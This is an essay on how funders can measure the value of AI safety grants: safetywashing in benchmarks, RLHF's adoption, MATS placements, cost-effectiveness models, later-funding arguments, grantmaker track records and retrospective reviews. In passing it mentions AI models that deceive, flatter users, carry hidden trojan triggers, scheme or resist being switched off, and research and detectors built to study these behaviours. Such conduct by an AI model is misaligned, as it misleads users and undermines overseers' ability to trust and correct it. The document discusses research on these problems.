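| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 0.33 |
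| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. So a company could raise its scores on the first few benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They found a similar problem with the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, while a purer measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

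The finding is fairly convincing, partly because the senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had also helped create ETHICS. But the sample is small. Even if all 26 models were independent, the true correlation for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and many of the models belong to the same families. A high correlation suggests that companies would have improved the score anyway, which leaves less for a grant to achieve. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

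In 2025 Ren, Hendrycks and others released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Companies adopted another benchmark, GPQA, as a standard way to show how capable their new models are.

Funders can apply the same idea to a single project by asking a grantee to report one model's safety and capability scores with and without the new method. If the safety score rises while capability stays the same, the method probably caused the improvement. Funders would still have to judge whether the benchmark resembles the dangerous situation.

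### Adoption

A safety tool can't protect anyone until somebody uses it, so it makes sense to count adoption. Manifund counts two small grants from July 2023 among its successes, $2,500 to the website Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom. The recipients later collaborated on interpretability tools, and Manifund says DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's software. That is an impressive result for $27,500, but a company's researchers can use a tool for years without it affecting which models the company releases. The funder would learn more by asking those researchers whether the tool had ever changed a decision.

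The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, researchers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then they train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Few safety methods have been more widely adopted. AI companies used RLHF to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots, and Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research, calls it "today's primary alignment technique".

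Researchers have argued for years about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduced risk. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, defended it in 2023. He argued that researchers needed basic solutions before they could make progress on harder problems, and that RLHF had only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. Critics replied that it made chatbots commercially successful and drew more money into the race to build powerful AI. They also worried that it teaches models to win approval, which is not the same as being safe. Ren and colleagues list the argument that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy them partly means making it smarter. The correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena fit that argument. The growth of sycophancy is weaker evidence against RLHF, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same trend in base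 models, which are not trained this way.

Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, helped establish RLHF early on at OpenAI and DeepMind. Yet Resolution describes most of the AI companies' approaches to alignment as reactive, with no principled way to tell when they will fail. So a person can think RLHF is useful and still doubt that it will work on much more powerful systems.

Companies adopt a method when it is worth the cost. RLHF made their products better, so they would probably have adopted it whether it raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe. Adoption is better evidence when a method costs the company money and attracts no customers. If a company delayed a profitable release because a deception detector gave a warning, the detector's funder would have good reason to think the company took the tool seriously.

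### Placements and the MATS figures

Training programs tend to report placements, meaning graduates who go on to work in the field. A placement reduces risk if the program changed the person's career, the work is useful, and the graduate does it better than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

The best-known figure, which Coefficient Giving repeats from MATS, is that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. MATS later made a slightly narrower claim, that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in the field. Coefficient is not entirely independent, since it funds MATS and its chief executive disclosed, in the letter that repeats the figure, that his wife had joined the MATS staff.

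In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programs responded, and 78% of them were working on alignment. This placement rate included 49% who were working or interning in the field and 29% who were doing independent research. Independent researchers often live on short grants, so funders can raise the placement rate by paying graduates to stay. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS said it was also looking up where each graduate worked, so its newer figure may be more reliable.

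Even a perfect count of placements wouldn't show what MATS achieved, because the program admits only 4% to 7% of applicants and selects for research skills and an interest in AI safety. People with those traits are the most likely to enter the field without help. An 80% placement rate could mean that MATS added 10 people to the field per 100 fellows, if 70 would have entered it anyway, or 60, if only 20 would have.

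To tell these cases apart, MATS would need to know what happened to similar people who did not attend. The waiting list is a much better comparison group than rejected applicants as a whole, most of whom were weaker candidates. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions data, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, around 120 received offers, and another 63 went on the waiting list. MATS could follow the last two groups for two years, leaving out anyone who later got a place from the waiting list.

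The same analysis suggests that admission involves a good deal of luck. In three cohorts, a coding test helped predict who got in but was unrelated to mentors' later ratings. All the application data together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, which makes these relationships look weaker than they are. But if luck decides many of the close cases, applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff should be similar, and comparing them would be fairly informative.

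If 80% of MATS fellows and 60% of waitlisted applicants ended up in the field, one cohort would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a ten-point difference with the same probability would take about four cohorts. MATS could make the comparison stronger by drawing lots for the last few places. Some of the people it turned away would join other programs, so the comparison would measure how much MATS adds beyond the alternatives. A funder choosing between programs would want to know this, but would still have to judge how useful the graduates' work is.

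### Turning counts into research value

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published models that convert participants into a common unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of present-day work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. The QARYs for each participant are

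type × ability × ∫ (labor × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over 60 years. The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it. In Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), a professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

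The model's baseline is paying $500,000 for a scientist ten times as able as average to spend a year researching trojans instead of something irrelevant. Multiplying ten times the ability by ten times the relevance gives 100 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which fall to 84 after adjusting for discounting and productivity. The table also includes results from the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

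| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
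| Atlas, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

In the model, the social event is 170 times as cost-effective as the scientist. It cost about $15 per person, which implies roughly 350 guests, and the Center counted anyone it thought had stayed for more than five minutes. Many guests were professors, and the model assumes that the event shifted the guests' research slightly toward safety for years afterwards. Multiplied together, these assumptions give about 0.4 QARYs per guest.

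Nobody measured how much the programs changed the relevance of people's research. For the trojan prize, the Center assumed that half of the entrants' research was already on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and the other half had a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It assumed that the prize raised this average to 5.15. The Center based these figures on the beliefs of people who knew the programs, which it calls "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". It also assumed that the social event changed people's research almost as much as the workshop did. If the event had only a ninth of the workshop's effect on each person, its advantage would disappear.

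The relevance weights matter even more. The Center modeled a hypothetical prize for research on making AI systems averse to seeking power, which it considered 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It estimated that this prize would produce 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the trojan prize, with $15,000 less in prize money. According to the Center, a program's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. Surveys of participants can't settle which weights are right, because the weights reflect the Center's opinion of which research reduces risk.

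The discount rate in the Center for AI Safety's models mostly affects comparisons between students and professionals. The Center values research 20% less for each year of delay, so one year of research now is worth six years of research eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year would trade that same year for only 0.23 years of later research, according to the Center's introduction to the models, so changing this one input can change the comparison 26-fold. The models also give no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so they can't help a funder choose between research and policy.

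The Center was open about most of this. It published its code, described its inputs as first guesses and gave its own summer course a poor score. Readers still asked which numbers came from evidence and which from the Center's views, and one reader could not find the scientist's tenfold ability in the code. The models are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for ranking programs. For instance, the Center suggested comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group, which would replace the guess about how much the event changed their work.

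### Later funding and the Timaeus argument

Manifund has used a different proxy, later funding, to argue that one grant justified its whole regranting program. In August 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group that studies how neural networks develop during training. SFF gave $455,000 that fall. In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution. A month later Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

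Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors as if they had invested in a startup. It attributes 20% of Resolution's grant to Timaeus and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

(0.2 × $160 million) / $599,700 ≈ 53

At 53 times its original value, the $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting. This shows that the program paid for itself only if later funding measures how much good an organization does, 20% is a fair share for Timaeus, the early donors' stake doesn't shrink as others give, and those donors deserve credit for what followed.

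The share is reasonable, since four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the guaranteed part reduces Manifund's $7.6 million to $5.15 million, slightly less than the program's budget. Manifund also assumes that donors buy the same share of the organization each year, but doesn't subtract what later donors take from earlier ones. If each year's donors had bought 20%, three later rounds would have cut the original stake to 51% of its size (0.8³), reducing the $7.6 million to $3.9 million.

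The bigger problem is that Manifund's method is circular, because it judges one funder's decision by another funder's opinion. Startup investors also rely on one another's opinions for years, but a startup eventually has to find customers. Resolution has no customers, and Coefficient is its only funder so far. If Coefficient has misjudged Resolution, the $7.6 million figure is wrong too, and nothing in Manifund's method would reveal the mistake. The size of a grant also reflects what the work costs. If Resolution found a way to do the same research for $80 million, it would be twice as cost-effective, but Manifund's formula would halve the value of the early donation.

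After seeing how its grants had turned out, Manifund picked Timaeus. It expects a few hits to produce most of the value, so it argues that a handful of successes "can prove the value of our program." This is partly right. If one grant produced enough value to justify the whole budget, the failures couldn't cancel that out unless some of them did harm. But one success is weak evidence that the regrantors are skilled. If each of Manifund's 331 grants had a 1-in-300 chance of leading to a success this large, no matter who chose it, there would be a 67% chance of at least one.

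It is also unclear how much would have happened without the grant. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the money let the group "start months earlier than we otherwise would have", which suggests that it would have started anyway. MATS also claims some of the credit by counting Timaeus among the organizations its alumni founded. If Timaeus had needed MATS's training, Manifund's money and SFF's money, each of the three could truthfully say that Timaeus would not exist without it, but a donor who added up their claims would count Timaeus three times.

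Using later funding as a target would make this worse, since the easiest way to score well would be to back projects Coefficient is about to fund. One commenter on Manifund's post welcomed a similar incentive, because small funders can get money to a project sooner. But Manifund (2025) had said that good regrants go to projects larger funders don't yet know about, and that neither it nor its donors wanted to replace money those funders would have given.

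Manifund's best reply is that Coefficient's decision is informative even though it isn't an outcome. The regrantors had only a plan for a six-month project to go on, while Coefficient could look at nearly three years of research and had far more money at stake. If better-informed people reached the same conclusion, the regrantors probably noticed something real in 2023. Manifund also considers counterfactual impact when it ranks its successes. It is less excited about its $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, because that money came after $2 million from other funders.

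Starting early also has value. Suppose Timaeus would have started three months later without Manifund, losing 5% of a five-year effort. Of the $32 million attributed to Timaeus, 5% is $1.6 million, or 11 times what the regrantors gave. By that estimate the grant was excellent, but its value did not cover the cost of the whole program. Manifund could test whether its regrantors are good at spotting such projects by comparing later funding for all 331 grants with later funding for the projects they considered and turned down. That comparison would measure how well they predict the decisions of larger funders.

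## Track records of researchers and grantmakers

A track record is the past results of a person or organization, used to predict future results. Funders rely on track records partly because it is often easier to tell whether someone has done good work than whether a new plan will succeed. For example, when Coefficient Giving funded Resolution, it could look at what some of the founders had already done at Timaeus.

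### Three kinds of track record

Suppose the two researchers who want $300,000 for a deception detector work at a small nonprofit, and a regrantor recommends them. The researchers' record consists of the papers and tools they have produced and the projects they did or didn't finish. The nonprofit's record includes projects by people who have since left, and how it has hired staff and managed money. The regrantor's record consists entirely of other people's work. The regrantor's main contribution was choosing whom to back, so a fair assessment would also have to cover the people the regrantor turned down.

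Trusting a track record assumes that somebody measured the past results correctly, that the results came more from skill than luck, and that the skill carries over to the new work. Each assumption can be wrong, and one LTFF grantee's record shows how hard the first is to check. In the fund's report on May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe its support for Logan Smith, who received $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model, and Zhang counted such work among the field's most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft objected that similar work by Anthropic was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. Even after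 the papers were published, people disagreed about whether the grant was a major success.

Robert Miles's grants from the LTFF raise doubts about whether skill at one kind of project carries over to another. Miles makes videos about AI safety that typically get 100,000 to 200,000 views, and the LTFF was his first significant funder. It later gave him another $121,575 for videos and other projects, including an online FAQ. Zhang thought the other projects were probably less valuable than the videos, but the grant's main investigator still rated them well above the fund's marginal grants.

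A funder with no strong view of an organization's plans may still support it because of its record. Oliver Habryka supported a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the field, mainly because of its leaders' past work. He was not particularly enthusiastic about any one of its roughly 15 projects. Two other managers who examined the grant closely were unconvinced, but it passed in a vote.

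### Funding people rather than projects

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it could work, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for work that grew out of it. The story appeals to people who think funders should choose good scientists and leave them alone, but one success doesn't show how many scientists ignored their reviewers and got nowhere.

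For a fairer comparison, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on funders such as the NIH. HHMI appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction whenever they like. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project and is hard to renew after a failure.

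The researchers removed 49 people who had no good match in the other group, gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed. HHMI's support was associated with 39% more papers, 55% more papers in the most cited 5%, and 97% more in the most cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, which are papers that did worse, after adjusting for each paper's age, than anything they had written before their appointment. A hits-based funder would expect both more hits and more flops from people who take bigger risks.

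The results are limited because HHMI scientists had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting scientists about to try something new, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a program for such a narrow elite could grow much larger.

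The most important detail for AI safety funders is that expert juries had chosen the scientists in both groups for their record and promise. The study is therefore evidence about how to treat good people after choosing them, not about whether a record predicts success better than a proposal does. HHMI was lenient at its first review, dropping 15.5% of its scientists, and dropped 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's achievements affected renewal only at the second review. The two groups' output did not differ until four or five years after the appointments.

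Few small grants in AI safety offer anything similar. The LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 toward nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, though some managers were skeptical of his proposed research. The fund was backing the person more than the project, and he went on to produce several publications and get into four of the six PhD programs he applied to. But a funder that supports a promising researcher for nine months has copied only HHMI's way of choosing people. To copy what Azoulay and colleagues studied, it would also have to promise several years of money and accept some failures.

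### How a narrow win affects later funding

Researchers with good records usually have several past grants, which funders may take as a sign of quality. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tests how much of this success comes from having won once, using early-career grants of €250,000 from the Dutch research council. The council ranks applicants by score and funds those above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff are almost identical to those just below it, so large differences in their later careers should be due to the grant.

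| Later result | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Applicants who narrowly won a grant received about €180,000 more over the next eight years than those who narrowly missed, not counting the first grant. Sociologists call this pattern, in which success brings more success, the Matthew effect. Winning produced no detectable increase in publications or citations.

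Some of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied for mid-career grants less often. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the narrow winners (26/59) and 25% of the narrow losers (10/40) succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a grant. By this estimate, the difference in application rates explains about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. Using the winners' success rate instead gives about 8 points. The rest may have arisen because reviewers respected the earlier award, or because the winners had money and time to prepare better proposals.

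The Dutch effect may be unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with 14 programs at six funders in Europe and Canada. Near the funding line, 20% of the winners and 18% of the losers received later funding. Winners were more likely to apply again, but their later applications did not get better reviews. The study tracked applicants only within the same funder, so it would have missed any funding they received elsewhere.

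These studies suggest that a funder shouldn't give much weight to the grants on an applicant's CV. A researcher who narrowly won a grant three years ago may now have more grants and a better job than an equally good researcher who narrowly lost, without having done better work. The funder would learn more by reading both researchers' papers. The same problem affects Manifund's use of later funding to judge its regrantors, because an early grant can attract later money even if the regrantor chose no better than chance. The effect could be stronger in AI safety because the field has few large funders and they talk to one another, but nobody seems to have measured it.

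Attracting later money can still be a benefit, for example when a first grant keeps a capable person in the field who would otherwise have left.

### Skill and luck in a short record

Luck matters even more when successes are rare. A long run of failures can reveal a careless grantmaker, but it is much weaker evidence when the difference in skill is small. Suppose 10% of a good grantmaker's grants succeed, compared with 5% of a weaker one's. The chance of no successes in 20 grants is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% for the good grantmaker and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% for the weaker one, so the weaker one is only about three times as likely to have such a run.

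| Hits in 20 grants | Chance for the good grantmaker | Chance for the weaker grantmaker | What the record favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 36% | Weaker, 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | Weaker, 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 19% | Good, 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 19% | 6% | Good, 3 to 1 |
| 4 or more | 13% | 1.6% | Good, 8 to 1 |

Most of these records are poor evidence. The good grantmaker would need about 170 grants to have an 80% chance of a record that the weaker grantmaker would match less than 5% of the time. The number rises if reviewers miss some hits and mistake some failures for hits.

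Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because extreme results usually involve some luck. Suppose half of a large group of grantmakers are good, with 10% of their grants succeeding, and half are weaker, with 5% succeeding. If a donor picks those with at least four successes in 20 grants, a past success rate of 20% or more, about 89% of them will be good, and their next grants should succeed about 9.5% of the time. Grantmakers with no successes in 20 grants should succeed about 6.3% of the time. The two groups' past success rates differ by at least 20 percentage points, but their future rates should differ by only about three.

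The best comparison may be venture capital, where investors eventually find out which companies succeeded. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson) found that each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments predicted a success rate up to 8% higher on its later investments. This advantage faded with time. Much of the early success came from investing in the right places at the right times, and firms did not remain good at choosing them. Early success did give firms lasting better access to deals, by letting them invest in companies at later stages and alongside more partners. IESE (2019), the business school where Samila works, reports that the analysis covered 46,013 investments between 1961 and 2008 and found no evidence that successful firms were unusually good at spotting promising companies.

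Individual investors seem to differ in skill. In *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?*, Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf followed venture capitalists as they moved between firms. They found evidence of repeatable skill and estimated that partners explained performance two to five times as much as firms did. But an individual's results may also reflect a reputation that attracts good companies.

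Grantmakers can benefit from timing and access in the same way. Anyone who funded interpretability early would have backed some people who later became prominent, because the whole field grew. A well-known grantmaker also hears about promising projects sooner than an unknown one. To separate skill from these advantages, a donor could compare the grantmaker's choices among the available projects with those of others who funded the same kind of work in the same year.

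### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

From 2017, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. EA Funds, which ran it, launched the Transformative AI Fund with a new full-time team. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Caleb Parikh, who had led the LTFF, explained that the new team did not keep the old name because it would have given them a reputation they hadn't earned. He considers the LTFF's track record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement".

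The venture capital evidence on individual partners supports Parikh's decision. The decision was also candid, since a familiar name would have helped the new fund raise money. But it is hard to attribute the record to particular people. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report already announced a new team, and only four of the nine people who wrote the report for 2023–24 had helped write the previous one. If 16 managers had split responsibility for the 820 grants equally, each would have had about 51, far fewer than the 170 needed in the example above.

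The standard for getting a grant also changed. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that the fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted half of the applications it had not immediately rejected. Over the next 11 months it made 141 grants and accepted less than a quarter. A manager who joined in 2022 might therefore have a lower success rate than one who joined in 2023 without being any worse at choosing.

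The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, also affected its track record. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh were legally complicated or could harm the Centre's reputation, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to political advocacy. Over time, Parikh began to consider only grants the Centre could comfortably handle. The same managers might choose differently at another organization, so their past grants are an imperfect guide to their future ones.

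If every result were known, 820 grants would be plenty to judge the fund as a whole. A 10% hit rate would produce about 82 hits and a 5% rate about 41, and luck would almost never produce a gap that large. But the fund published few results. Zhang and colleagues described seven of the 141 grants in detail and included a section on outcomes for only three. They probably chose the seven partly because those grants were interesting, so nobody can estimate a success rate from them. In the earlier period, 52 of the 327 grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

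More than one organization can now draw on the LTFF's record. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which some LTFF managers started in 2023, lists AI safety grants that its team recommended at the LTFF as its own past grants. They include $200,000 for computing at the University of Cambridge. This is reasonable if a track record belongs to the people who made the grants rather than to the fund, but a donor should check who recommended each grant and whether that person still makes the decisions. Habryka and Parikh have taken their experience to Lightcone Commons. Parikh also advises the Transformative AI Fund, but its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Lundin's grants there are more relevant to the new fund than most of the LTFF's grants.

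Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, similarly does not think its 2023 endorsement of the LTFF applies to the fund's successor, according to its *Transformative AI Fund*. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* based the endorsement mainly on the quality of the LTFF's applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and the fund's ability to use more money, rather than on measured results. The evaluation also found that the fund needed to improve its written reasons for grants. Poor records make it harder to tell afterwards whether a manager was right for the stated reason or just lucky.

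Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once it has a track record. The LTFF's managers gave the fund about $0.9 million to start with. At $50,000 per grant, that would pay for 18 grants, all made in the few months before the evaluation. An evaluator could check how quickly the fund answers applicants and how well it explains its choices, but would learn almost nothing about whether it chooses projects that succeed. Giving What We Can also counts the managers' transfer of money as a good sign. This is reasonable, but the transfer reflects their expert judgment of the new team, not the team's results.

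Researchers who never worked at the LTFF could still learn from its old grants. They could find out which kinds of projects tend to get finished, for example by comparing six-month stipends with grants to new organizations. They might also be able to copy the Dutch study. LTFF managers compared each application's average score with a cutoff, so somebody with access to the files could follow applicants just above and just below it to measure how a grant changed their careers and output. The study would have to account for changes in the cutoff and for exceptions that managers made.

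### Newcomers and small first grants

A funder that insists on a track record will miss people who haven't had a chance to build one. According to a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the fund's overstretched staff relied heavily on personal networks, which made applicants they knew much more likely to get funding. Sempere's review of early LTFF grants found that experienced grantees did better, so experience may be a useful signal. But favoring it too strongly means the same people keep getting the chance to add to their records.

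Small first grants can help researchers without a track record build one. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical project in AI safety. The project led to a published test, which found that models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks often don't do so on harder ones. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes a similar role for the new fund, which typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens.

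A first grant also gives the funder information, and the grant's value depends on how good that information is. Suppose a proven researcher produces one unit of useful work a year for $100,000. One newcomer in ten would produce five units for the same salary, and the others would produce none. Funding newcomers at random yields an average of half a unit per $100,000, so the proven researcher looks like the better choice.

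Suppose the funder first gives 20 newcomers $10,000 each for a short project. If 80% of the excellent ones and 10% of the others do well enough to earn a full year's funding, the funder will support 1.6 excellent people and 1.8 others on average. It will spend $540,000 and get eight units, or about 1.5 per $100,000. But if the short project is a poor test, which 50% of the excellent newcomers and 30% of the others pass, the funder will spend $840,000 for five units, or 0.6 per $100,000. It would have done better to back the proven researcher. Small grants therefore work best when the project shows ability quickly, as an experiment or a piece of software can, and somebody looks carefully at the results.

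Bol and colleagues suggest that giving smaller grants to more scientists could reduce inequality without making science less efficient, at least in fields with modest costs. A reviewer of the later replication proposed shorter grants to give people "multiple chances to be lucky", but noted that researchers would spend more time on applications and have less job security. These proposals conflict with the lesson from HHMI, where long support seemed to help people take risks. A funder could combine the two approaches by starting many people on short grants and giving several years of support to those who do well.

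Funders can also tell rejected applicants how close they came. Bol and colleagues recommend this because strong candidates who narrowly miss may otherwise conclude that they have no chance. The LTFF turned down 666 of 825 applications in the 11 months to March 2024. Even a standard sentence inviting the strongest rejected applicants to try again might have kept some from giving up.

Large funders will find it hard to make many small grants themselves. If a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving awards $30 million in a year, as Muehlhauser expects, grants of $10,000 would require 3,000 decisions, or about 12 every working day. Coefficient would have to let smaller funds and regrantors make most first grants to newcomers, and then judge the newcomers by the work they produced.

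## Retrospective reviews of finished grants

A retrospective review judges whether finished grants achieved what the funder hoped. Suppose the funder of the deception detector reviews that grant three years after paying the two researchers. It can ask whether they did the work, which means building a tool that catches deceptive models in tests. It can ask whether the work mattered, which depends on whether a company acted on a warning it would not otherwise have had. It can also ask whether the funding decision was sound, given what the grantmaker knew at the time.

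Reviewers can reach different verdicts on the quality of the work, its impact, and the decision to fund it. The researchers may build an excellent tool that no company uses. A well-chosen grant with a 10% chance of success will usually fail, and a carelessly chosen one will sometimes succeed. Reviewers judge impact by estimating what would have happened without the work, and they need a record of what the grantmaker knew and expected to judge the decision.

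### Sempere's review of early LTFF grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. To get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time, Sempere ran brief searches on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a forum where many AI safety researchers post) and mostly did not contact the grantees.

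| Result | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The table leaves out five more grants, worth $195,000, which Sempere did not evaluate because of a perceived conflict of interest.

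Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. If the six grants with very little information all succeeded too, the share would be 17 of 23, or 74%. Those six were larger than average, so the range is wider when measured in dollars, from 41% to 76%. Sempere at first took a grantee's absence from the internet as a sign of failure. Following up on some of the grants showed that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the true share is probably above 48%.

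Yet Sempere calls the outcome "a 30 to 40% success rate" and finds it intuitively disappointing. The review does not show how Sempere calculated this rate. Sempere may have counted only grants that beat expectations as successes and left out those with little information, which gives 6 of 17, or 35%. The share of money that went to the 11 successful grants, 41%, is also close to that range.

When a reader asked whose expectations lay behind ratings such as "more successful than expected", Sempere replied that the standard for each grant was whether the grantee achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale or something similarly valuable. The ratings therefore mostly measure whether grantees did the work. Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 for his videos. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000.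 Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider social change, which is hard to measure.

Another grant gave $50,000 to a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The organizer reported that the money had kept the center open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but noted that the case for the center's impact had hardly changed in three years.

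Readers interpreted the results differently. One thought the fund's managers were well calibrated, since six grants beat expectations and six fell short. Another thought so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risks. Sempere suggested it might be taking the right amount. All three views fit the data, because a success rate doesn't show how valuable the successes were.

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but published only two. Some current LTFF managers saw the full version, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere kept the rest private because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, and because quick, speculative judgments would sometimes be wrong. This was considerate, especially toward people with small grants and no organization behind them, but outsiders can't check the ratings and other funders can't learn from the failures.

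### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, a critic looked for the game and found no trace of it. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator, and had since stopped developing it.

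The critic argued that the grant would have been a poor use of money even if the company had finished the game, because Miles had already explained the problem clearly in videos from 2017. The same $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. The critic wrote that donors expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. The critic also reported finding many other disappointing grants, some worse, and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's record.

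The manager who led the evaluation of the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again, but defended the original reasoning. Money was unusually plentiful in mid-2022, games seemed a promising way to explain ideas about safety, and most early-stage ventures produce nothing. At market salaries, $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good software engineer's time. The manager told donors who wanted GiveWell's standards of rigor not to give to the LTFF. Another manager pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, so it could not spend nearly as much time on each grant.

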